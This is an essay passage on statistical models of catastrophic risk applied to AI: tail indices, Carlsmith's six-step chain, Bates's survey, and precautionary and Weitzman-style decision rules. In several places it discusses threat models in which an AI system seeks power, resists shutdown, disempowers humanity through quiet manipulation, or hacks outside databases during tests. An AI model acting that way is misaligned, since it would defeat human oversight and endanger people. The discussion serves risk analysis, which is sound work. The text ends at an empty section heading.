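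The AI researcher Neel Nanda similarly replies that a person's reasoning about a large system is itself a small system and so can easily be wrong. Chau answers that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or finds a flaw in the method. He thinks Nanda's argument suits questions like Pascal's wager, where evidence is hard to collect. Chau's answer works for coins, because people have flipped a great many of them, but it is weaker for AGI, which has no track record. Past industrial revolutions are a small sample of a different kind of event.

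The 1% for a common cause still needs a justification. One of Chau's readers estimates the risk of extinction at a few per cent by adding up specific routes, such as a powerful agent trained towards the wrong goal or a person who deliberately builds a destructive system. The reader then wonders whether each route gets a non-zero probability because of good arguments or only because of a reluctance to write zero. If it is reluctance, Chau's objection holds.

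### Extrapolating to extinction

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo extrapolates from past conflict deaths to the death of everyone. He takes yearly conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000 as a share of the world's population, and fits power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years. The fitted line gets steeper as he restricts the data to worse years. The fit to the worst 32 years gives a chance of about 9 in a trillion that conflict kills everyone in a given year.

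When Grilo includes almost half of the 601 years, his estimate of the yearly risk of extinction through war is close to 0.012%, which is 14 million times higher. Stephen Clare, another researcher, had put the chance of extinction through war between 2023 and 2099 at 0.95%, which implies roughly the same yearly risk. Grilo also fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years. The median estimate of extinction risk was zero and the 95th percentile was 5% a year. He rightly dismisses the 5% figure, since at that rate humanity would almost certainly have died out by now.

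Grilo prefers his lowest power-law estimate because it uses the most extreme years, but those years are a weak basis for extrapolation. Deaths in the worst 32 years range from about 0.6% to 0.99% of the world's population, less than a factor of two, and he extrapolates from there by a factor of 100. The very worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, mostly because of the Thirty Years' War, so they are not independent events. Their death tolls also depend on a correction for missing records that multiplies deaths in those decades by 11 or 12. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and suggested the correction, called it little better than a wild guess.

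Counting deaths by year also makes the tail thinner, because it splits a long war into several smaller losses. Grilo suggests that we should expect the steepening, since deaths can't exceed the population. But that limit is 100 times the number of deaths in the worst year in his data. In the earlier S-shaped example, a limit that far away lowers the chance of a loss by only about 1%.

In reply to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an earlier version of the argument, Clare wrote that Grilo's estimate was "so infinitesimally small that something must be going wrong". He conceded that his own estimates had been too high and should have given more weight to other models, and he recommended averaging over models instead of taking the median. With averaging, someone who is 99% confident in Grilo's lowest figure and gives 1% weight to the model with a 0.012% yearly risk should estimate a yearly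 risk of about 1 in 800,000, over 100,000 times Grilo's figure.

*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts individual catastrophes of every kind since 1500 and finds a tail index of about 1 for those that killed at least 1% of the population. Events of that size have happened about twice a century, and events that killed at least 10% about once in five centuries. Extrapolating this trend to 100% would give one extinction every 5,000 years. However, only about ten events since 1500 reached the 1% threshold, so the standard error on the index is about 0.3, and the 10% rate is based on roughly one event.

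### Dragon kings

All these extrapolations assume that the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argues that they often don't. Sornette calls an extreme event a "dragon king" if it lies beyond the power law that fits the rest and comes from a different mechanism, often near a tipping point. His six examples include financial crashes, epileptic seizures and the rupture of materials. On this view, extrapolating from the smaller events underestimates how often the largest occur.

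Grilo mentions this possibility but replies that the tail could just as well become steeper beyond the observed range. That is a fair starting point for a hazard we know nothing about, but a runaway process could raise the chance of an extreme loss by much more than a steeper tail could lower it. Suppose the power law has an index of 2, which gives an event a 0.01% chance of being over 100 times larger. If one event in 1,000 also sets off a separate runaway process that makes it that large, the chance rises to 0.11%, or 11 times as much. A steeper tail could lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

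Some evidence supports the existence of dragon kings. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) reports that the largest falls in financial markets lie far above the distribution that fits 99% of falls. The two-humped distribution of blackouts described earlier may be another example. But *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that the evidence is inconclusive in several proposed cases, and that a dragon king needs an extra amplifying mechanism, which may not always be present. With only one or two outliers, it is hard to tell whether such a mechanism produced them or they arose by chance from a very heavy tail.

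A dragon king may give warning signs because it has its own mechanism. Sornette has used patterns that build up before a break to forecast material failures and the ends of financial bubbles. According to *Prediction* (2010), nobody can diagnose a black swan drawn from a power law in advance, because it differs from smaller events only in size.

### Is any of these hazards a fair comparison for AGI?

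The argument for using the war record is that it already includes major technological change. Grilo notes that weapons improved throughout the 600 years he studied. Clauset finds that a model with constant rules fits the period from 1823 to 2003, when states acquired aircraft and nuclear weapons.

The fit is only limited reassurance, because a large change could go undetected in the data. There were only five large wars between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939, yet Clauset calculates that this quieter pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. If nuclear weapons made the worst possible war much deadlier, we couldn't learn that from a record with no nuclear war between major powers. Similarly, we couldn't tell from a few years of AI incidents that a new kind of system had changed the tail.

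Pandemics resemble some feared AI disasters because pathogens copy themselves, as software can, but a pathogen doesn't plan around a quarantine. Cyber events share AI's infrastructure and its dependence on a few suppliers, and they show how people can limit damage. Henderson and colleagues recall that as word of the NotPetya attack spread, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers by hand. That defence might not work against a system able to resist shutdown. Researchers have also measured cyber losses in money or victims, never in mass deaths, so using the cyber tail index for extinction assumes that deaths follow the same pattern as financial losses.

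Another comparison is with the extinction of intelligent species. One of Chau's readers asks why the disappearance of other human species after *Homo sapiens* spread doesn't count as evidence, though scientists still debate how much our species caused it. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) lists the argument in favour of this comparison that most arguments about superhuman AGI depend on intelligence and so apply to intelligent species too. It also lists the objections that biological causes of extinction may differ from AGI-related ones and that humans may be qualitatively different from superhuman AGI. A record of extinct species could give a rate of extinction, but not a tail index, because it contains no smaller losses to extrapolate from.

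Which past losses are the right comparison depends on how AI causes the disaster. If people use AI to start wars, spread diseases or attack computer networks, the losses may have much the same tail as those hazards have now, with a tail index (α) somewhere between 0.5 and 1. AI could then raise the risk by making such events more frequent, even if α stayed the same. None of these records contains a smaller version of a takeover by an AI system that resists human control. If such a takeover is possible, it would be a dragon king, an extreme event produced by a different mechanism from the smaller ones, and estimating its probability requires evidence about that mechanism rather than a longer record of losses.

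## How does uncertainty about the inputs change estimates of AI catastrophe?

Nobody can extrapolate the chance of an AI takeover from smaller takeovers, so people usually split the event into steps and judge how likely each step is. They are very unsure of those judgements. This uncertainty can raise or lower the overall estimate, depending on whether that estimate is above or below 50%, whether the errors in different steps are related, and which kind of average people use.

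### Chains of conditional probabilities

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He lists six steps, estimates the probability of each given that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position | 65% |
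| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

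Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. He later raised his overall estimate to about 10%. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain and keeps his other four figures gets 9.9%.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned the chain into an interactive model. Users set the six probabilities with sliders, compare their result with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and choose how much weight to give to outside comparisons, such as the record of past predictions of doom. More recently, Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presented a tree of many routes to disaster. Readers enter their own probabilities and see which assumptions most affect the total.

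Carlsmith's chain ends in a yes-or-no outcome, so it doesn't show the size of other losses or the shape of their tail. Only the fourth step includes a dollar amount, and his figures imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage. The next step concerns control of the world, which has no dollar value, so the two steps can't be used to calculate a tail index. Participants in a workshop on the interactive model also found that the $1 trillion stage was a poor fit for some takeovers, such as a quiet one achieved through manipulation and economic pressure.

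### Uncertainty about one probability

People who are unsure of a small probability often think their estimate could be several times too high or too low, rather than off by a few percentage points, and log-odds are a convenient scale for this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 2 to them multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and subtracting 2 divides the odds by the same factor.

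Suppose that the true log-odds are equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below a central estimate:

| Central estimate | 2 lower | 2 higher | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 98.5% | 77% |

Uncertainty more than triples the 1% estimate but lowers the 90% estimate by 13 points. The curve that converts log-odds ℓ into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), has the same S-shape as the harm function tested earlier. Its second derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), changes sign at one half, so the curve is convex below 50% and concave above it. By Jensen's inequality, uncertainty therefore raises low estimates and lowers high ones. A 1% probability can fall by less than one point but can rise much further. A wider spread pulls the average further towards one half. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 4 higher or 4 lower, the 1% estimate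 averages about 18%.

The same arithmetic applies to a 1% chance of rain, so this convexity gives no reason to think that AI losses accelerate or have a heavy tail. The arithmetic also applies only if 1% is the middle of the range on the log-odds scale. Someone who reached 1% by averaging over everything they consider possible does not need to correct their estimate.

### Uncertainty along a chain

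If the inputs to a chain vary independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so uncertainty changes the overall estimate only if it changes an input's average. Suppose each of Carlsmith's six inputs is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower in log-odds than his estimate, independently of the others. The averages of the four inputs he put above 50% fall, the averages of the two he put at 40% rise to about 46%, and the overall probability drops from 5.1% to 3.8%.

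The result is very different if the inputs rise and fall together. The probability of catastrophe is 58% if all six are 2 higher and 0.007% if all six are 2 lower, an average of 29%. Two people could agree on every central estimate and its uncertainty, yet get 3.8% and 29% because they disagree about whether the errors are related.

There are reasons to expect the inputs to be correlated. If AI turns out to be more powerful than people expect, companies have more reason to deploy it, they give it more important work, and people find it harder to stop. The interactive model leaves out these correlations. Increasing the uncertainty around Carlsmith's inputs in that model lowered the median estimate from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean, because a few very high values balanced many low ones.

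Whether the median rises or falls depends on how people frame the chain. Someone who answers 50% to six questions about what must go wrong gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. If the questions are instead about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same answers give a 98.4% chance of catastrophe. The AI researcher Nate Soares favours the second framing because he thinks many things must go right. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) also starts from survival, but estimates the risk by considering different ways humanity might survive. If any one of those ways is enough, catastrophe requires all of them to fail, so the estimated risk is again a product that shrinks as the list gets longer.

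### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argued that people who multiply single best guesses overestimate the danger. He wrote it for a 2022 contest in which the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in existential risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. He adapted Carlsmith's steps by assuming that people build AGI, removing the 2070 deadline, and excluding catastrophes that an AI was told to cause. He averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the six averages, which gave 18.7%.

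For his main result, Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the question of why humans see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer separately picks a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions, then multiplies the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Bates preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds and converting back, and which gave 1.6%. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

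Low products are so common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the answer to the last question is 100%. The geometric mean of 1.6% depends heavily on the most extreme answers. Dropping the lowest and highest tenth of answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised it to about 7%.

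The method also showed that the question that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones was whether a misaligned system could grow powerful enough to disempower everyone. This excludes the question of whether somebody would deliberately tell an AI to destroy humanity. Self-described experts put the probability that a misaligned system could become this powerful at about 75%, and other respondents put it at about 50%. Knowing which question separates the worlds best is useful for deciding what to study, even if the headline figure is wrong.

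### Which average answers which question

The main objection in the comments on Bates's essay uses an example with two coin flips. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin is one that lands heads 99% of the time, and if it lands tails, the second coin is one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip is heads is 50%, the ordinary average of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the two chances don't add up to one.

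Bates replied that he had averaged the odds, not the probabilities, which correctly gives 50% here. But this works only because the two coins are mirror images. If the second coin lands heads either 1% or 49% of the time, the chance of heads is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who believed the 9% would refuse a bet that pays $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails, although the bet gains $5 on average.

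Bates's own results are a more direct problem for his 1.6% estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In 7.6% of his simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. If we are as likely to live in each kind of world as his simulation suggests, these high-risk worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points, which is more than his whole estimate.

The geometric mean is appropriate when forecasts of the same risk differ because of noise. For example, two forecasters might give 0.14% and 6.9%, as in the first row of the log-odds table. If both are estimating the same risk and their errors are symmetric in log-odds, averaging the log-odds cancels the errors and recovers 1%. If instead there are two equally likely worlds with risks of 0.14% and 6.9%, the chance of catastrophe is 3.5%. Calculating the probability of catastrophe, or the expected number of deaths, therefore requires the ordinary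 average over the worlds one considers possible.

In the study of alien civilisations, by contrast, the question was how likely it is that there are none nearby. Suppose a coin flip decided whether the universe contains 10 billion civilisations or only ours. The average would be about 5 billion, but there would be an even chance that we are alone. The average doesn't answer this question because it is about the share of possible worlds at the bottom of the distribution. An AI catastrophe is a single event that happens or doesn't, so its probability is the average over possible worlds.

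Bates's more general reply was that any single number leaves out the distribution, which people need when they choose what to do. He gave the example of buying a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. If that figure averages a 50% risk for houses wired by a careless electrician and a 1% risk for the others, it is worth finding out who wired the house. This is a good argument for studying which kind of world we live in, but the chance of a fire is still 10% until the buyer finds out.

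Bates's survey also can't show how many worlds are low-risk, because it measured disagreement between people and each respondent gave only one number per question. An answer of 10% could mean that half the worlds have a risk of 9.9% and half 10.1%, or that nine worlds in ten have a risk of 0.1% and one in ten has a risk of 99.1%.

Respondents who gave a high answer to one question also tended to give high answers to others. Mixing different people's answers removed this correlation, which lowered the average. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the ordinary average was 17.3% rather than 9.65%. If the correlation reflects only general pessimism, mixing may be harmless, but if it reflects real links between the steps, mixing understates the risk by almost half. Bates called this the strongest argument against his method.

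Survey averages have the same problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% and mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Answers from the language models in the study were about a fifth as spread out, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

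### Estimating losses as well as probabilities

*Dark Speculation* starts from the fact that nobody has a list of the ways AI could go wrong. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined, and proposes a routine for moving events out of the last group. An agency writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would occur and how much damage it would do. The agency adds the result to its total, publishes it and writes another scenario.

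The template is an exercise the US Treasury already runs under its terrorism insurance programme. In one case, it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. In a comparable AI scenario, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a school or company laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars.

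If scenario k occurs λₖ times a year on average and costs ξₖ each time, the expected yearly loss from all scenarios is the sum of λₖξₖ. A scenario that occurs once in 200 years and costs $40 billion adds $200 million a year. An analyst who relies on history and has only a 25% chance of thinking of the scenario would leave out $150 million of that on average. The proposal is meant to correct this error of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

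The model in *Dark Speculation* goes further than Carlsmith's chain because it estimates how large losses are, but it gives little information about their tail. Its simplest version assumes exponential losses, which are thin-tailed. The general version allows any distribution with a moment-generating function, which is the average of e^(sZ) over possible losses Z. If that average is finite for some positive s, the tail is thin. *Dark Speculation* also cites work on extreme insurance losses and says its framework can cover them. Its formula for the expected loss holds for a power law with a finite mean, but its formula for the variance requires a tail index above 2. Wars, epidemics and cyber losses all seem to have an index below 1, so for losses like those both formulas need a cap on the size of the loss.

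The exercise would be more informative about tails if underwriters reported both the loss they expect a scenario to exceed one time in ten and the loss they expect it to exceed one time in a hundred. If severity is exponential, the second figure is twice the first. If severity follows a power law with an index of 0.65, the second is about 35 times the first, unless the ceiling limits it.

*Dark Speculation* allows for underwriters' mistakes but assumes that their errors in the size of a loss average out to zero. That may not be true for unprecedented events. If underwriters are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average of their estimates is about five times the truth. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates would remove this bias, for the same reason that the geometric mean works for forecasters looking at one risk.

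Other limits are harder to fix. The model assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but one attack may inspire others, and a failed power grid may bring down banks. Analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what they haven't imagined. A misaligned AI system could choose a harm that nobody had prepared for, so the paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret. The best safeguard in the design is separating writers from underwriters, because people find it easier to call a frightening scenario improbable if they didn't invent it.

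### Are such numbers worth having?

Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has given 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

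The Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, made a broader case against these numbers in 2026. Its writers, who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom, think precise-looking figures distract from the actual routes to disaster. They call misalignment an incoherent idea because people use the word both for a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and for one that hacks a website against its instructions. They also argue that the alarming incidents all happened in tests designed to push models to their limits, and that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war started with AI would be unthinkable even if most people survived.

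The last point is right, and it is a good reason to estimate the whole range of losses. A 1% chance of an event that kills a billion people means 10 million expected deaths, as many as a 0.125% chance of an event that kills all 8 billion. A chain that ends in extinction leaves out the first event. The complaint about misalignment is weaker. Bates's survey separated an AI ordered to cause a catastrophe from one that escapes control, and forecasters can judge either without agreeing on what all humans want. Tests don't always contain the harm, since the journal's own account of one describes agents hacking into outside databases.

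In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted October 2026), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities rest on personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing resembles human extinction caused by AI closely enough to supply a record. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids because physics describes how they move, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress. They object to governments restricting people based on a number nobody can justify to those people.

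*Dark Speculation* raises the related difficulty that probabilities make sense only for events people can describe, and some AI disasters are beyond anything anyone has described. A forecaster can avoid this by defining an event by its size. "AI kills at least 1,000 people by 2030" is clear even if nobody can list the ways it could happen. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project whose AI forecasters do this for disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford, who is otherwise sceptical of p(doom), points out that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

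Forecasts for disasters of several sizes would also show what forecasters believe about the tail. Suppose they gave a 10% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people and a 0.5% chance to one that kills at least 800 million. A power law through those two points would have an index of 0.22, far below the 0.5 to 1 seen in wars and epidemics. Either the forecasters expect the worst disasters to have a separate cause, or their two answers are inconsistent. Asking them which is true would be more useful than asking for another single number.

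Others defend the numbers but want people to read them differently. *We're all going to die?* accepts a percentage if readers understand it as a level of confidence and not as lottery odds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, concedes that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but adds that analysts can express uncertainty without using a probability. One reader of the 2024 essay also pointed out that refusing to use the estimates doesn't settle what governments should do. If nobody can say whether the risk is high or negligible, any policy, including leaving AI unrestricted, has to work tolerably well in both cases.

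## Does the choice of model change what should be done?

How much the choice of model matters depends on the decision. An insurer has to know how losses of every size add up, so the shape of the tail affects almost everything it does. A government trying to prevent extinction mostly needs to know the probability of extinction, and two people can agree on that probability while disagreeing about convexity and tail indices.

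### Ruin and repeated exposure

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* applies the precautionary principle only to ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and is irreversible. A gambler who loses everything, for example, cannot keep playing to win it back. For local or recoverable harm, Taleb and his co-authors recommend ordinary risk management and cost-benefit analysis.

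Their main argument is that the chance of ruin approaches certainty as a risk is repeated, however small the risk is. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each year, the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%. At 0.1% a year it is 9.5%, and at 0.01% it is 1%. Taleb and his co-authors therefore advise treating any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable.

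The conclusion requires the risk to persist. If it starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth every year as people learn to control the technology, the chance of ruin never exceeds about 9.5%, however long they continue. Uncertainty about the annual risk p also lowers the estimate, because the chance of ruin is a concave function of p. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it averages 1%, but the chance of ruin within a century is 47%, compared with 63% when p is known to be 1%. The 63% figure fits a world in which AI companies keep releasing more capable systems without getting better at controlling them, but not one in which most of the danger comes during a short transition.

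The rule is also hard to apply to repeated choices. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes that a precautionary principle gives different answers depending on whether it covers one choice or a whole set of choices. Suppose a regulator blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of ruin, and companies release 100 slightly better models, one at a time, each with a 0.1% chance of ruin. Every release passes, although together they carry a 9.5% chance of ruin. Vredenburgh adds that the releases may even be compulsory when judged one at a time, because each brings large benefits at a tiny risk. The principle doesn't specify which scope to use. She expects politicians to judge each choice separately, as they have with climate change.

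Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only when the harm is systemic and its tail is heavy. This rule could mislead a regulator who judges the tail from existing AI incidents. If extinction would come from a separate mechanism, such as a system that resists shutdown, the smaller losses could have a thin tail even if the chance of extinction were 1%.

### Is the cost of ruin infinite?

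Taleb and his co-authors argue that destroying all of humanity is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. As destruction approaches 100%, they write, the harm goes to infinity, because the future ceases to exist. Any nonzero probability of ruin multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This harm function is extremely convex, and the conclusion is the same whether losses short of ruin are thin-tailed or heavy-tailed.

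The claim that ruin is an infinite loss conflicts with the premise that a constant yearly risk makes ruin certain eventually. Under that premise, the future that ruin would destroy has a finite expected length. With a background risk of 0.1% a year from all other causes, for example, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. Losing them would be an enormous but finite loss, which decision-makers can compare with other losses.

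An infinite loss also stops the rule from choosing between two courses that both carry some risk of ruin. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers have a combined 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and that advanced AI would halve it. Over a century, the risk from those dangers would fall from 9.5% to 4.9%. If survival were the only goal, developing AI would be worth a one-off risk of ruin of up to about 4.9%. Waiting ten years would add about half a percentage point to the risk from the other dangers, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered AI's own risk by more than that. These figures are invented, but some calculation of this kind is unavoidable when inaction is also dangerous.

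Taleb and his co-authors reject the equivalent argument for genetically modified crops. They compare telling people to accept such crops to avoid famine to urging them to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they warn that a new technology introduced to reduce one risk often creates others. Their reply is strongest where a safer remedy exists. They mention vitamin supplements as an alternative to rice modified to contain a precursor of vitamin A, and they suggest feeding people the corn that the United States turns into fuel. For AI, the comparison should likewise be with the safest technology that could do the same job. For example, a narrow model that designs vaccines might reduce the risk from pandemics without the dangers of a system that can act on its own.

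They deny that their principle would paralyse progress, because most innovation consists of local experiments whose failures others can learn from. A pedestrian who crosses the road carelessly doesn't cause other people to do the same. Whether their argument holds for AI therefore depends on whether a failed AI experiment stays local.

### How improbable must a disaster be before we can ignore it?

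*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This rule doesn't depend on infinities. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI therefore need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. He mainly criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering".

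He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. He doesn't specify what would count as a flight for AI. It could be a year, a new model or the whole technology. The choice matters because a risk of one in 10 million per year adds up to about one in 100,000 per century. A one in 10 million chance that 8 billion people die means 800 expected deaths.

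The rule follows from ordinary expected value. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a harm H is worth taking if the probability of the harm is above C/H. A harm 1,000 times as large lowers this threshold by a factor of 1,000.

A larger disaster justifies a precaution at a lower probability, but under a power law it is also less likely. The tail index determines which of these probabilities falls faster. Suppose an AI accident that kills at least 1,000 people is just likely enough to justify a precaution. One that kills at least a million would justify it at a thousandth of that probability. If the tail index is 2, the larger accident is a million times less likely, so it doesn't justify the precaution. If the index is 0.5, it is only about 32 times less likely, so it does. With an index below 1, the case for precaution gets stronger with the size of the disaster, up to the ceiling.

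Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the severity of an outcome reveals little about its probability. It warns that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable. Its example of good practice is how physicists in 1942 handled the question of whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it, and the first test went ahead three years later.

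The objection applies to anyone who multiplies a guessed probability by infinity, but it doesn't refute Price. His rule sets how much evidence we need before dismissing a danger, not how likely the danger is. The physicists followed it by investigating an improbable disaster until they could rule it out. They could also rely on physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI has no counterpart to it. Price's low threshold is easiest to defend for research, which is cheap. Banning a useful technology would sacrifice far more, so the same formula requires a much higher probability.

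### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The strongest argument that heavy tails should change policy comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The simplest form of the argument has four steps.

1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and Weitzman sets its value at C^(−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much.
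2. Suppose the logarithm of C has a normal distribution whose spread is known. The average value of an extra unit of future consumption is then finite.
3. In practice, nobody knows the spread, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data turns the normal distribution into one with a power-law tail.
4. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially as the logarithm of C falls, but the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power law. The exponential always wins, so the average is infinite.

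Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost all its income to make disaster slightly less likely. It combines a heavy tail, which comes from not knowing the spread, with a steeply convex response, which comes from the value of consumption to people who have almost none. People discussing this subject often confuse the two.

Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, and avoided it by putting a floor under consumption, below which society dies. He linked the floor to a number λ that measures how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. Estimates for one person's life are roughly 100 times annual consumption, and he thought the figure for a civilisation should be much higher. With γ equal to 2, his formulas imply that people would give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a probability q of destruction. For a 0.5% chance and a λ of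 1,000, that is 83%, as he reports. With a λ of 100 it is 33%, so the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

Weitzman asked whether such a principle would "freeze all progress", and how to compare the bad tail of climate change with the tails of proposed remedies such as geoengineering. He lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes and says each needs its own assessment. He worried less about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes, and wild plants have survived the competition. Taleb and his co-authors also start from heavy tails but reached the opposite conclusion about these crops. They disagree about biology, which the mathematics of tails can't settle.

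### Nordhaus and Pindyck

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) sets out more simply. The loss of welfare has to grow without limit as consumption C approaches zero, and the probability of such low consumption has to fall slowly enough. A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough for the theorem to hold. If 1/C follows a power law with tail index a, the average loss of welfare is finite only if a is greater than γ − 1. This is the earlier rule for a power-law stressor, with harm that grows like the (γ − 1)th power of 1/C.

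Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption falls toward zero. Under that assumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinous. He also points out that the theorem leaves out policy. An asteroid too large to deflect could add an unlimited amount to expected loss and still have no bearing on what to do. Finally, he found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption had tails too thin for the theorem to apply.

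In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that his argument doesn't depend on one mathematical form. Standard climate models extrapolate the damage from a few degrees of warming to extreme temperatures that nobody has observed, and other equally plausible extrapolations lead to much stricter policy recommendations. An assumption about unobserved extremes can therefore decide the result even without the infinity. Weitzman also noted that Nordhaus's model uses the utility function that Nordhaus criticised.

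Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that the thinner tail can sometimes justify the stricter policy. He compared two distributions for global warming, one exponential and one a power law with index 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. He then assumed that above some temperature, the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising. Using his formulas with γ equal to 2, the average value, compared with 1 if there is no warming, is:

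| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Exponential (thin tail) | Power law (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 7°C | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If harm levels off at 7°C of warming, the thin tail makes preventing warming more valuable than the power law does, because it gives more weight to moderate warming. It puts the chance of at least 2°C at 36%, compared with 23% for the power law. If harm levels off at 20°C, the heavy tail matters much more. Which tail calls for the stricter policy therefore depends on where harm levels off.

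### What carries over to AI

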